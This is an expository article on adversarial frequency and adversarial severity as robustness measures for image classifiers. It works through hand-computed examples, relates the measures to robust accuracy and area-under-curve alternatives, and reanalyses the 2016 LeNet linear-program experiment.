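# Adversarial frequency and adversarial severity: how often a neural network can be fooled, and how small a change suffices

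## The two measures and what they count

Adversarial frequency and adversarial severity measure how easily small changes to an input alter a neural network's answer. Frequency is the share of inputs for which some small change alters the answer. Severity is the average size of the smallest change that does so, counting only those vulnerable inputs. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues proposed both measures in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) because they distrusted the usual way of comparing networks. Researchers would use a search algorithm to find inputs that fooled a network, retrain the network on them, and run the same algorithm again. If it found fewer such inputs, they called the new network more robust. But a network can learn to resist one algorithm while another still fools it just as often, so Bastani and colleagues wanted measures that did not depend on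 any particular search.

### Small changes and how to size them

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The input here is an image, stored as a grid of numbers. In an 8-bit grey image, each number runs from 0 to 255. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 numbers per image and ten possible labels. The network computes a score for every label and returns the one with the highest score.

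An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network gives a different answer although a person would not. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues produced one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple explanation. Suppose part of a network multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Shift each of the n pixels by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The sum changes by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Because this change grows with the number of pixels, and images have many, it can be large even though no single pixel moves by more than ε.

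*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes three common ways to measure the size of a change to an image. L0 distance counts the pixels that changed. L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between the two images. L-infinity distance is the largest change made to any single pixel value. If one pixel goes from 100 to 118, another goes from 40 to 35, and the rest don't change, the L-infinity distance is 18. If all 784 pixels of a digit change by 18, the L-infinity distance is still 18, but the L2 distance rises from about 19 to 504. Bastani and colleagues use L-infinity distance throughout. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 20 on the 0 to 255 scale appears there as about 0.078.

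The threshold, written ε, is the largest change that counts as small. Bastani and colleagues set it at 20 on the 0 to 255 scale, both for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They reason that changes within the threshold should not alter a person's answer. Goodfellow and colleagues start from the stricter idea that a classifier has no reason to react to changes smaller than 1/255 of an image's range, because an 8-bit image discards them. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) uses changes of 16 or less in most of its experiments, since people see these as faint noise if they see them at all. Much larger changes, towards 128, can make a picture unrecognisable even to people, in which case a new answer from the network is hardly a mistake.

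The threshold is therefore a judgement about human perception, and it depends on the kind of image. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale. That is more than three times what Bastani and colleagues allow for the same digits. They could defend the larger threshold because nearly every MNIST pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink", and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

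### Two habits before 2016

Szegedy and colleagues measured the smallest change that fools a network by searching for the closest image it would label wrongly. They reported the average distortion needed to bring accuracy down to zero, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel on a 0 to 1 scale, which is L2 distance divided by a constant. On MNIST the averages ranged from 0.058, for a network with two hidden layers, to 0.14, for a linear classifier trained with an extremely strong penalty on large weights. That linear classifier got 20% of unaltered test images wrong, against 1.64% for the network, so a poor classifier can evidently have a large average distance. The average also doesn't show the spread. An average of 0.1 could mean that every image needs a change of 0.1, or that half need almost none and the other half need about 0.2.

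Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the size of the change and counted errors. Their fast gradient sign method works out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), then moves every pixel by exactly ε in that direction. With ε at 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered MNIST digits wrong, and a stronger network, of a type called maxout, got 89.4% wrong. A maxout network trained on such examples got 17.9% wrong. These error rates are easy to compare, but they don't show whether a smaller change would have been enough. Every example the method finds lies at distance ε, so the method can't be used to estimate severity, as Bastani and colleagues point out in a footnote.

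A fixed-budget attack searches for any adversarial example within ε, so it estimates frequency but not severity. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest successful change, so it estimates both. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticize current benchmarks for still evaluating networks at a single arbitrary ε, and base their own evaluation on minimum-norm attacks.

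### Definitions

Everything starts from a single image. Let f be the classifier and x an image. Bastani and colleagues call f (x, ε)-robust if every image within L-infinity distance ε of x gets the same label as x. The pointwise robustness of f at x is then

ρ(f, x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust }

where "inf" (infimum) means, for practical purposes, the smallest such value. In plain words, ρ is the distance from one input to its nearest adversarial example.

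Adversarial frequency is the probability that this distance falls within the threshold, for an input x drawn at random from the kind of data the network is meant for:

φ(f, ε) = Pr[ ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ]

Adversarial severity is the expected distance, given that it falls within the threshold:

μ(f, ε) = E[ ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ]

Nobody has the full distribution of inputs, so in practice one estimates both from a test set X:

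φ̂ = (number of images in X with ρ ≤ ε) ÷ (number of images in X)

μ̂ = (sum of ρ over the images with ρ ≤ ε) ÷ (number of images with ρ ≤ ε)

Take a made-up test set of four images and a threshold of 20.

| Image | ρ | Within the threshold of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | yes |
| B | 10 | yes |
| C | 16 | yes |
| D | 50 | no |

Three images out of four are vulnerable, so the frequency is 75%. The severity is (4 + 10 + 16) ÷ 3 = 10. With a threshold of 12 instead, only A and B count, so the frequency falls to 50% and the severity to (4 + 10) ÷ 2 = 7. The network is the same in both cases, so neither number means much without the threshold. Raising the threshold can never lower either number, so it tends to make a network's frequency look worse and its severity look better.

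Plotting frequency against the threshold gives the frequency curve. For these four images, it rises in steps of a quarter at 4, 10, 16 and 50. Frequency and severity together determine the area under the curve up to ε, which is φ × (ε − μ). Scionis and colleagues plot the mirror image, the share of inputs that the network still gets right as ε grows. They call this curve ρ(ε), so ρ in their notation is not a distance.

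Finding ρ exactly is infeasible for most networks of practical size. A search returns the nearest adversarial example it finds, which is never closer than the true nearest one. As Bastani and colleagues note, the estimated frequency on the tested images can therefore be too low but never too high. Estimated severity can be too low or too high. If a weak search returns 22 instead of 16 for image C, C is no longer counted and the estimated severity becomes 7, which is worse than the true 10. If the search instead returns 8, 12 and 18 for A, B and C, all three are still counted and the estimate becomes 12.7, which is better than the true value. Severity is also calculated from fewer images than frequency. If 1% of a 10,000-image test set is vulnerable, severity is an average over 100 images, and if no image is vulnerable, severity is undefined.

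### Why severity leaves out the robust inputs

The severity above deliberately excludes image D. Bastani and colleagues argue that once a network is robust at an input up to the threshold, the degree of robustness beyond it "does not matter". If the threshold marks the point past which people might start to hesitate, the difference between a ρ of 50 and a ρ of 200 has no practical meaning. Yet moving D from 50 to 200 would raise the plain average over all four images from 20 to 57.5, while the severity would stay at 10 because A, B and C are as easy to fool as before.

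Two networks can have different vulnerable images, so their severities may be averages over different sets. A difference in severity need not mean that any one image became easier or harder to fool.

Some later papers drop the condition. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) describes adversarial severity as the expected minimum distance over all inputs, and lists its independence from ε as an advantage. This measure is reasonable and closer to what Szegedy and colleagues reported, but in the example it gives the plain average of 20, whereas the 2016 definition gives 10. Readers therefore have to check which definition a paper uses when it reports severity.

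### Two traps in the wording

A smaller μ is worse, because it means that smaller changes are enough to fool the network on its vulnerable inputs. Bastani and colleagues state this, but then use "severity" in its everyday sense, in which low severity is good. They describe a network with "high adversarial frequency but low adversarial severity" as one whose adversarial examples mostly lie about ε away from the original images, so low severity there means a μ close to its maximum. Their network with low frequency and high severity is rarely fooled, but small changes suffice when it is, so its μ is small. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) use the same phrasing in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, a few lines after noting that a smaller value means a less robust model. Calling severity "better" or "worse" avoids the confusion. With a threshold of 20, for example,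 a μ of 18 is better than a μ of 3.

Adversarial frequency is a proportion of inputs. It is unrelated to frequency in image processing, which describes how rapidly brightness varies across a picture, with fine texture at high frequencies and broad shapes at low ones.

### Frequency and robust accuracy

Most current work reports robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change within ε, including no change. Adversarial frequency is closely related to one minus robust accuracy, but it differs because it compares the network's new answer with its original answer rather than with the correct label. Bastani and colleagues somewhat encourage readers to equate the two by writing that frequency corresponds to the accuracy on adversarial examples in earlier papers.

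Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguished three definitions of a successful attack. Under "prediction change", an attack succeeds if the network's answer on the changed input differs from its answer on the original. This is the 2016 definition, and it needs no true labels. Under "corrupted instance", an attack succeeds if the answer on the changed input differs from the true label of the original. Robust accuracy uses this definition. Under "error region", an attack succeeds if the answer on the changed input differs from the true label of the changed input. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the third definition in general settings, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that researchers usually cannot measure it, because nobody has labelled the changed inputs.

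The relation between frequency and robust accuracy follows from going through the cases. If the network gets an image right, the image counts against robust accuracy exactly when some change within ε alters the answer, that is, when ρ ≤ ε. If the network gets an image wrong to begin with, the image counts as a failure with no change at all. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) uses the same split when it writes robust error as natural error (the ordinary mistakes) plus boundary error (the right answers that a small change can overturn). Frequency covers every image with ρ ≤ ε, right or wrong, so the only failures it misses are the stable mistakes:

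1 − robust accuracy = φ(f, ε) + Pr[ f is wrong about x and ρ(f, x) > ε ]

The gap cannot exceed the ordinary error rate. It is therefore at most one percentage point for a digit classifier with 99% accuracy, which rarely matters, but it could reach twenty points for a classifier with 80% accuracy.

Whether frequency equals one minus robust accuracy depends on which images the network gets wrong. In the four-image example, suppose the network is wrong only about D, the image at distance 50. Frequency is still 75%, but robust accuracy is zero, because A, B and C are vulnerable and D is already misclassified. If the network is instead wrong only about A, at distance 4, robust accuracy is 25%, and one minus that is 75%, the same as the frequency. Even a useless classifier can have an adversarial frequency of zero. One that answers "7" to every image does, because no change alters its answer.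 Anyone who reports frequency should therefore report ordinary accuracy beside it, as Bastani and colleagues did.

According to Diochnos and colleagues, prediction change and error region agree when the network is right about the original inputs and a small change does not alter the true label. Both conditions hold fairly well for an accurate image classifier and a modest threshold. They do not hold everywhere, and for a simple family of logical rules over strings of bits, Diochnos and colleagues found that the definitions led to significantly different bounds. In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) warns that the literature still often mixes up the definitions, sometimes creating apparent contradictions that disappear once each author's definition is clear.

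### The two claims of 2016

Bastani and colleagues make two claims about their measures. The first is that frequency is "typically the more important metric", because a network with low adversarial frequency is robust most of the time. This reason is close to a restatement of the definition, and it supports the claim only if ε is roughly right and all inputs matter about equally. If two networks swap ranks when the threshold moves from 20 to 15, a ranking by frequency at 20 depends heavily on a choice that nobody can make precisely.

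They also claim that severity can separate networks with similar frequency. This is useful only if the difference in severity is larger than the error of the search that produced the distances, and if it matters to someone whether fooling a network takes a change of size 3 or 18, when both count as small. Wang and colleagues repeat both claims in their survey much as the 2016 paper states them. Both concern how real networks behave and what their users need, so the formulas cannot show whether either is true.

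## Ten images worked by hand: how the measures come apart

The three networks below and their numbers are fictitious. All three classify the same ten images correctly, so adversarial frequency equals one minus robust accuracy here. The distances are exact, with no search error, and the threshold is 20.

| Network | Distances up to 20 | Images beyond 20 | Frequency | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
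| A | 16, 17, 18, 18, 19, 19 | 4 | 60% | 17.8 |
| B | 2, 4 | 8 | 20% | 3 |
| C | 4, 10, 16, 18 | 6 | 40% | 12 |

Network A has an adversarial example within the threshold for six of the ten images, and each requires a change of at least 16. Network B has one for only two images, but changes of 2 and 4 are enough. B is more robust by frequency, since its frequency is a third of A's. A is more robust by severity, because its severity is almost six times B's and a higher value means that larger changes are needed to fool the network.

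The ranking by frequency also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 15, A has a frequency of zero and an undefined severity, while B has a frequency of 20% and a severity of 3. The two frequencies are equal at 17, and A's is higher from 18 upwards.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give a toy example in which the more robust of two classifiers depends on the threshold. Both classifiers separate the data perfectly. Changes within one threshold can fool the first classifier on half the points and the second on none. At twice that threshold, the first still fails on half the points, but the second fails on all of them. They also prove that for any two sets of thresholds that share no member, there exist data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every threshold in the first set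 and the other is more robust at every threshold in the second.

They also found crossings among published CIFAR-10 networks. Of four networks trained for robustness, the one trained on adversarial examples had the lowest robust error at a threshold of 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). A network trained with a different method, which builds robustness into the loss, had robust errors of 43% and 73% at the same thresholds. Both thresholds are within the range researchers normally use for these images.

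### When severity moves the wrong way

Suppose retraining moves network C's images at 16 and 18 past the threshold and leaves the other eight where they were. Two images are now harder to fool, and none is easier. Frequency correctly improves, falling from 40% to 20%, but severity gets worse, falling from 12 to (4 + 10) ÷ 2 = 7.

Severity can also improve when the network becomes easier to fool. If the only change to the original C is that one robust image drops from 25 to 19, frequency rises to 50% and severity becomes (4 + 10 + 16 + 18 + 19) ÷ 5 = 13.4, which is better than 12.

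Both results occur because severity is averaged over only the vulnerable images, and that set changes with the network. Suppose n images are vulnerable, at a mean distance of μ. If one of them, at distance d, moves past the threshold, severity changes by (μ − d) ÷ (n − 1). If another image becomes vulnerable at distance d, severity changes by (d − μ) ÷ (n + 1). So severity gets worse whenever the image that leaves was farther away than average. In C, losing the image at 18 takes severity from 12 to 10, and then losing the one at 16 takes it to 7.

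This is probably common in practice, because the images that retraining can most easily push past the threshold are presumably those already close to it. Fooling the network on those images nearly always takes a larger change than on the average vulnerable image, so a modest but real improvement can be expected to make severity look worse. A drop in frequency accompanied by worse severity is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the remaining failures have become more serious.

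Severity also doesn't help much against a network that has learned the threshold itself. Risse and colleagues warn that training can move images to just beyond the chosen threshold, which lowers the robust error without making the network much more robust. They examined published networks that other researchers had trained with a method that enlarges the margin around each image. The curves for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST (a similar collection of clothing images) change slope at about the threshold used in training, which they take as a possible sign of the problem. In network C, moving the images at 16 and 18 to 20.1 would halve the frequency. Severity would fall to 7 whether the two images moved to 20.1 or to 200.

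Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) note in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* that researchers judge fixed-distortion attacks by their probability of success, and attacks that always succeed by their expected distortion. Other attacks search for the smallest successful change and sometimes find none. Averaging the distortion of such attacks over only their successes can make a stronger attack look worse, because it also succeeds on images that need large changes.

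### The area under the frequency curve

One way around the problem is to combine frequency and severity into a single number:

φ(ε) × (ε − μ(ε)) = ∫₀^ε φ(t) dt

The right-hand side is the area under the frequency curve from 0 to ε. The curve rises by one tenth at each image's distance and never falls, so an image at distance 4 adds a strip one tenth high that runs from 4 to 20, with an area of 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6. An image beyond 20 adds nothing. For network C, the total area is (16 + 10 + 4 + 2) ÷ 10 = 3.2. Four tenths of the images add strips, with an average length of 20 − 12 = 8, so the left-hand side, 0.4 × 8, is also 3.2.

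The general derivation follows the same steps. Write 1{ρ ≤ t} for a quantity that equals 1 if ρ is at most t and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is φ(t), so

∫₀^ε φ(t) dt = ∫₀^ε E[ 1{ρ ≤ t} ] dt

= E[ ∫₀^ε 1{ρ ≤ t} dt ]

= E[ max(ε − ρ, 0) ]

= φ(ε) × E[ ε − ρ | ρ ≤ ε ]

= φ(ε) × (ε − μ(ε))

The second line swaps the expectation and the integral, which is allowed because the integrand is never negative. The third line holds because the inner integral is the length of the interval from ρ to ε, or zero if ρ exceeds ε. The fourth line drops the inputs that contribute zero and multiplies the average over the rest by the fraction of inputs they make up. If no input is vulnerable, μ is undefined, but the area is zero.

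A smaller area is better. The calculations for the networks above are:

| Network | φ × (ε − μ) | Area |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 2.17 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.2 × 17 | 3.4 |
| C | 0.4 × 8 | 3.2 |
| C with 16 and 18 moved past 20 | 0.2 × 13 | 2.6 |
| C with 25 moved to 19 | 0.5 × 6.6 | 3.3 |

The area moves in the right direction for both of C's changes, falling when two images become harder to fool and rising when one becomes easier to fool. It never moves in the wrong direction, because max(ε − ρ, 0) never increases as ρ grows.

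The identity also shows how much severity must change to offset a change in frequency. For a network with a frequency of 50% to match C's area of 3.2, its severity must be 20 − 3.2 ÷ 0.5 = 13.6. After the slip from 25 to 19, C's severity is 13.4, so the apparent improvement is 0.2 too small. When two networks have the same frequency, the one with better severity has the smaller area. This partly supports the claim by Bastani and colleagues that severity can separate networks with similar frequency, but the frequencies must be close enough that their difference doesn't outweigh the difference in severity.

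The area has an advantage over severity when the distances come from an imperfect search. Such a search can make the estimated severity too high or too low, but it can only make the estimated area too small. If it returns 6, 12, 19 and 22 for C's vulnerable images instead of 4, 10, 16 and 18, the estimated area is 2.3, below the true 3.2.

Still, the area gives small distances extra weight. An image at distance 2 adds eighteen times as much to it as an image at distance 19, so the area ranks A as far more robust than B, the reverse of the ranking by frequency. Dividing the area by ε gives the average frequency over all thresholds from 0 to 20, which is 6.5% for A and 17% for B. That average is informative if the size of the change varies, for instance because attackers face different limits. If every change up to 20 is equally easy to make and equally hard to notice, there is no reason for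 the extra weight, and A is three times as vulnerable as B.

Two networks can also have the same area even if they fail on different numbers of images and at different distances. A network that fails on all ten images at an average distance of 16.6 has an area of 1 × 3.4 = 3.4, the same as B, which fails on two.

### Three averages that are easy to confuse

Severity is the mean distance over the vulnerable inputs, E[ρ | ρ ≤ ε]. Another option is the mean over all inputs, E[ρ]. A third is the mean over all inputs with every distance above the threshold replaced by the threshold, E[min(ρ, ε)]. This capped mean contains the same information as the area, because min(ρ, ε) = ε − max(ε − ρ, 0), so

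E[min(ρ, ε)] = ε − φ(ε) × (ε − μ(ε))

The mean over all inputs also depends on the distances for the robust images. Suppose they all lie at 30, except the one at 25 in network C, and that C's images at 16 and 18 both move to 21 when they leave the vulnerable set.

| Network | Severity | Mean over all inputs | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.8 | 22.7 | 18.7 |
| B | 3 | 24.6 | 16.6 |
| C | 12 | 22.3 | 16.8 |
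| C with 16 and 18 moved to 21 | 7 | 23.1 | 17.4 |
| C with 25 moved to 19 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 16.7 |

Larger is better in all three columns. The mean over all inputs and the capped mean both move the right way in C's two changes, but severity does not. The mean over all inputs puts B ahead of A, but only because the robust images lie at 30. If they were at 22, A's mean would be 19.5 and B's 18.2, and B leads only when they lie beyond 25.25. The ranking therefore depends on distances above 20, which the threshold was meant to make irrelevant. The capped mean is the same in either case.

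The mean over all inputs is older than severity. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness as the average size, in L2 distance, of the smallest change that flips a classifier's answer. Serban and colleagues list this definition and the conditional one from 2016 as separate measures, as do Wang and colleagues, who also list a version that divides each distance by the image's L2 length. Some later papers, such as *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, call the mean over all inputs "severity", so a reported severity for network C could be 12 or 22.3.

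*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a mean over all inputs can be badly misleading. Randomized smoothing labels an image by running a network on many noisy copies of it and taking the most common answer. The larger the share of copies that agree, the larger the radius within which a theorem guarantees that the label won't change. The average certified radius is the mean of these radii over the test set, with zero for images that the classifier gets wrong. Each radius is a guaranteed lower limit on the L2 distance to an adversarial example, so it is not quite the same as ρ.

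Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always gives the same label can reach an arbitrarily large average if the evaluator uses enough noisy copies. On a test set with two equally common classes, this constant classifier labels half the images correctly, with complete agreement among the copies. Suppose a second classifier labels every image correctly, with 90% agreement. With 50 copies per image, the constant classifier scores 0.565 and the second scores 0.544. With 100 copies, the second is slightly ahead, 0.756 to 0.750. With 200 or more, the constant classifier always scores higher, starting at 0.913 to 0.909 with 200 copies.

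Real training methods show a related bias. Sun and colleagues compared several such methods with plain training on noisy images and found that the methods raised the average certified radius by increasing agreement on already easy images, while agreement on hard images fell. To confirm this, they discarded hard images during training, gave easy ones more weight and pushed agreement on the easy ones still higher. These changes alone produced the best average certified radius yet on CIFAR-10.

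Part of this problem is specific to randomized smoothing, where the certified radius grows steeply as agreement approaches 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% agreement raises the radius from 2.3 to 3.0 times the noise level, about the same gain as going from 50%, where the radius is zero, to 76%. But any mean over all inputs can rise because a few very robust images become even more robust, as happened when image D moved from 50 to 200 in the four-image example.

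A cap limits this effect, but it should be based on a judgement about which changes count as small, as a cap at ε is. The average certified radius already has a cap in practice, since the usual 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius of more than about 3.8 times the noise level. The number of samples sets that cap, regardless of which changes matter.

Several published measures are capped means under other names. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) proposes the area under the accuracy curve up to a maximum distance, divided by that distance, so that a perfect score is 1. With a maximum of 20, this is the capped mean divided by 20, which gives 0.935 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.84 for C. Scionis and colleagues use a similar area to compare attacks on the same network. Their maximum is the smallest distance within which every image is misclassified under at least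 one attack from a pool. If the best attack is used for each image, no distance exceeds this maximum, so the area is the plain mean over all inputs. A single weaker attack may need larger changes on some images, and those distances are capped.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes a variant that subtracts the accuracy of random guessing before taking the area. The constant classifier in the two-class example would then score zero, as it should. The paper objects that this variant uses the whole area above the baseline, regardless of what the classifier is for. It also criticizes a different measure for requiring a maximum distance that stays the same in every comparison. The capped mean has the same requirement, which seems hard to avoid because, without a maximum, distances that don't matter for the intended use can determine the result.

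### What the pair leaves out

Network C's four vulnerable images lie at 4, 10, 16 and 18. Suppose a second network has its four all at 12, and a third has them at 1, 11, 17 and 19. All three networks have a frequency of 40%, a severity of 12 and an area of 3.2. But at a threshold of 10, C fails on two images, the second network on none and the third on one.

The pair also doesn't include the smallest distance, which is 4 for C, 12 for the second network and 1 for the third. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* contrasts its average with the margin of a support vector machine (an older type of classifier), which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. The minimum matters when a single failure is enough to cause harm, but it is a poor basis for comparing networks in general because one odd image out of 10,000 can determine it.

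Some researchers report the median instead, as *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) does for L2 distance. Network A's median is 19. The medians of B and C lie beyond 20, because fewer than half of their images are vulnerable. A few extremely robust images cannot inflate the median, but B's two very fragile images don't affect it either. A better attack can also lower the measured median when the network hasn't changed. On one MNIST network, the paper's new attack found a median distance of 1.15, while an older attack found 3.24.

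The frequency curve keeps more of this information. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed such curves to make robustness analysis less dependent on one threshold. The curve gives both measures at any threshold. Frequency is the curve's height there. Severity is the threshold minus the ratio of the area under the curve up to that threshold to the height. The smallest distance is the point where the curve first rises above zero.

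Even the full curve doesn't show which image has which distance. If network C's image at 4 moved to 25 and its image at 25 moved to 4, the curve would stay the same, although one image would be much harder to fool and the other much easier. Detecting the swap would require comparing the distances image by image.

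## LeNet on handwritten digits: the 2016 experiment

Bastani and colleagues first tried their measures on LeNet, a small network from the 1990s that reads handwritten digits. They picked it because they found it substantially more robust than the networks in most earlier work. They trained a modified version on MNIST, estimated the distance ρ from each of the 10,000 test images to its nearest adversarial example, and calculated frequency and severity at a threshold of 20. The results are good evidence that a network trained to resist one search for adversarial examples can remain vulnerable to another, but much weaker evidence that severity can distinguish networks with similar frequency.

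### From a network to a linear program

Most of LeNet's layers compute weighted sums of their inputs. The modified version also contains ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Bastani and colleagues express the whole calculation as conditions on the image and on every intermediate number:

- Each weighted sum equals its inputs times their weights, plus a constant.
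- For each ReLU, either the input is negative and the output is zero, or the input is zero or more and the output equals the input.
- The score of the target label is at least as high as every other score.

The network gives an image the target label exactly when all these conditions can hold at once. To find the nearest such image, one adds the condition that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, and looks for the smallest ε that allows a solution. The distance ρ is the smallest of these values over the nine labels that the network did not give the original image.

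Without the "either ... or", this would be a linear program, a problem of minimizing a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves these quickly. But each ReLU has two alternatives, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear program. On their conference poster, Bastani and colleagues call the full problem NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

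They avoid the choice by letting the original image make it. They run the network on that image, note the input to each ReLU, and require the altered image to stay on the same side:

| Input to the ReLU on the original image | Condition on the altered image |
|---|---|
| zero or less | input ≤ 0 and output = 0 |
| more than zero | input ≥ 0 and output = input |

The published paper by Bastani and colleagues appears to print this rule with the two outputs swapped. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper pairs inputs and outputs correctly in the line just above, and under the printed rule even the original image would usually violate its own conditions. A NIPS reviewer noticed that the conditions looked switched in the manuscript, but the error stayed in.

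Fixing every choice leaves a single linear program, which covers only the images for which each ReLU's input stays on the same side of zero as for the original image. These images form a linear region, so called because the scores are linear functions of the pixels within it.

The restriction can miss a closer adversarial example, as a made-up network with one pixel, x, shows. The network has two labels, A and B, and one ReLU, whose output h is the larger of x − 12 and zero. A's score exceeds B's by x − 2 − 5h. The original pixel is 10, so h is zero and A leads by 8. The linear program keeps h at zero and therefore considers only pixels up to 12. In that range, A's lead is x − 2, which reaches zero at x = 2, so the program returns a distance of 8. Above 12, the ReLU switches on and the lead becomes x − 2 − 5(x − 12) = 58 − 4x, which reaches zero at x = 14.5, so the true distance is 4.5.

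Bastani and colleagues defend the restriction by citing the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples exist because networks behave linearly. If so, adversarial examples are most likely to lie in the linear region. Two reviewers of the Bastani paper were not convinced. One replied that a network can be approximately linear over a much larger area than the one where it is exactly linear. The other pointed out that the nearest adversarial example may lie outside the region. The region may even contain no image with the target label, in which case the program has no solution and the original image counts as robust.

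### Making it fast enough

Even this restricted linear program is very large, so Bastani and colleagues first solve it with only the equations. They then add any violated inequalities and solve again, repeating until the solution violates none. Leaving out inequalities cannot increase the smallest ε, so this final solution is also optimal for the full problem.

This cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds. The difference matters most for training on adversarial examples, which requires a search on each of the 60,000 training images. If the searches run one after another, they take about 25 hours at 1.5 seconds an image, and at least 83 days at two minutes.

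They saved more time by trying only one target label for each image, the one with the second-highest score, instead of all nine.

### Five networks and two searches

Bastani and colleagues compared the linear program with the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used. That search uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose method for minimizing functions, to minimize the network's loss for the target label plus a constant c times the size of the change. Increasing c favours smaller changes, which may not fool the network, so the search tries different values of c. The search used the same target label as the linear program and took about as long.

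They also retrained LeNet with each search. For every training image, they computed an adversarial example, added it to the training set and then continued training at a reduced rate. Some networks went through a second round, with new adversarial examples for the original training images. The results for all five networks were:

| Network | Accuracy | Frequency, L-BFGS | Frequency, linear program | Severity, L-BFGS | Severity, linear program |
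|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Trained on L-BFGS examples, one round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Trained on L-BFGS examples, two rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Trained on linear-program examples, one round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Trained on linear-program examples, two rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

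On the original LeNet, using the same images and threshold, the L-BFGS search found 132 vulnerable images and the linear program found 715, more than five times as many.

Bastani and colleagues also tried the fast gradient sign method, moving every pixel by 20. They left it out of the table because it found only one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images and four among the 60,000 training images. The paper does not explain why the method found so few. Anyone relying on it alone would have concluded that LeNet was almost perfectly robust.

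Some of the vulnerable images may be digits that LeNet already misreads. It misreads 92 of the test images, and adversarial frequency includes an image even if the network's original answer was wrong. Misread digits probably tend to lie near a point where the answer changes, so they could make up a large part of the 132 images that the L-BFGS search found, but at most 13% of the 715.

### What happens when a search overestimates distances

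A search that overestimates distances can miss vulnerable images but cannot wrongly count others as vulnerable, so the higher of two frequency estimates on the same images is closer to the truth. A reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues asked them to support their claim that their method was less biased just because it found more adversarial examples. Finding more is enough to support the claim for frequency, but not for severity.

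The error in severity has two parts:

estimated severity − true severity = (average overestimate on the images found) + (average true distance of the images found − average true distance of all vulnerable images)

The average overestimate is never negative, so it makes severity look better. The difference between the two averages is usually negative, because a search most easily misses images whose true distance is close to the threshold, where a small overestimate can take them past it. Leaving these images out makes severity look worse.

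Network C from the ten-image example has four vulnerable images, at distances 4, 10, 16 and 18, so its severity is 12. Suppose a search returns distances of 6, 12, 19 and 22 for these images. It counts only the first three as vulnerable and overestimates their distances by 2.3 on average. The true distances of those three average 10, which is 2 less than the true severity, so the two errors nearly cancel and the estimated severity is 12.3. The estimated frequency is 30%, while the true frequency is 40%.

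Errors may also have cancelled in the LeNet results. The two searches gave severities of 11.9 and 12.4, although one found fewer than a fifth as many images as the other. Their agreement therefore does not show that either figure is accurate.

Keeping the smaller of the two distances for each image could only have brought the distances closer to the truth. It would have given a frequency between 7.15% and 8.47%, depending on how many images both searches found.

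### Training against one search

Two rounds of training on L-BFGS examples reduced adversarial frequency by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%, when measured with L-BFGS. When measured with the linear program, frequency fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%. The second round slightly raised the linear program's estimate, from 6.89% to 6.97%, while the L-BFGS estimate continued to fall. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the L-BFGS search. It had learned to resist the kind of adversarial example that this search finds, but was about as vulnerable as before to others.

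The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A frequency φ measured on N images has a standard error of √(φ(1 − φ) ÷ N), which indicates how much φ would typically change with a different set of test images. If two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference between their frequencies is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Differences of less than about two standard errors can easily arise by chance.

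After the training, the linear program found 18 fewer vulnerable images, with a standard error of about 36. It should have found about 179 fewer if the training had made LeNet a quarter less vulnerable in general. The data are compatible with little or no general improvement, but not with a fall of a quarter.

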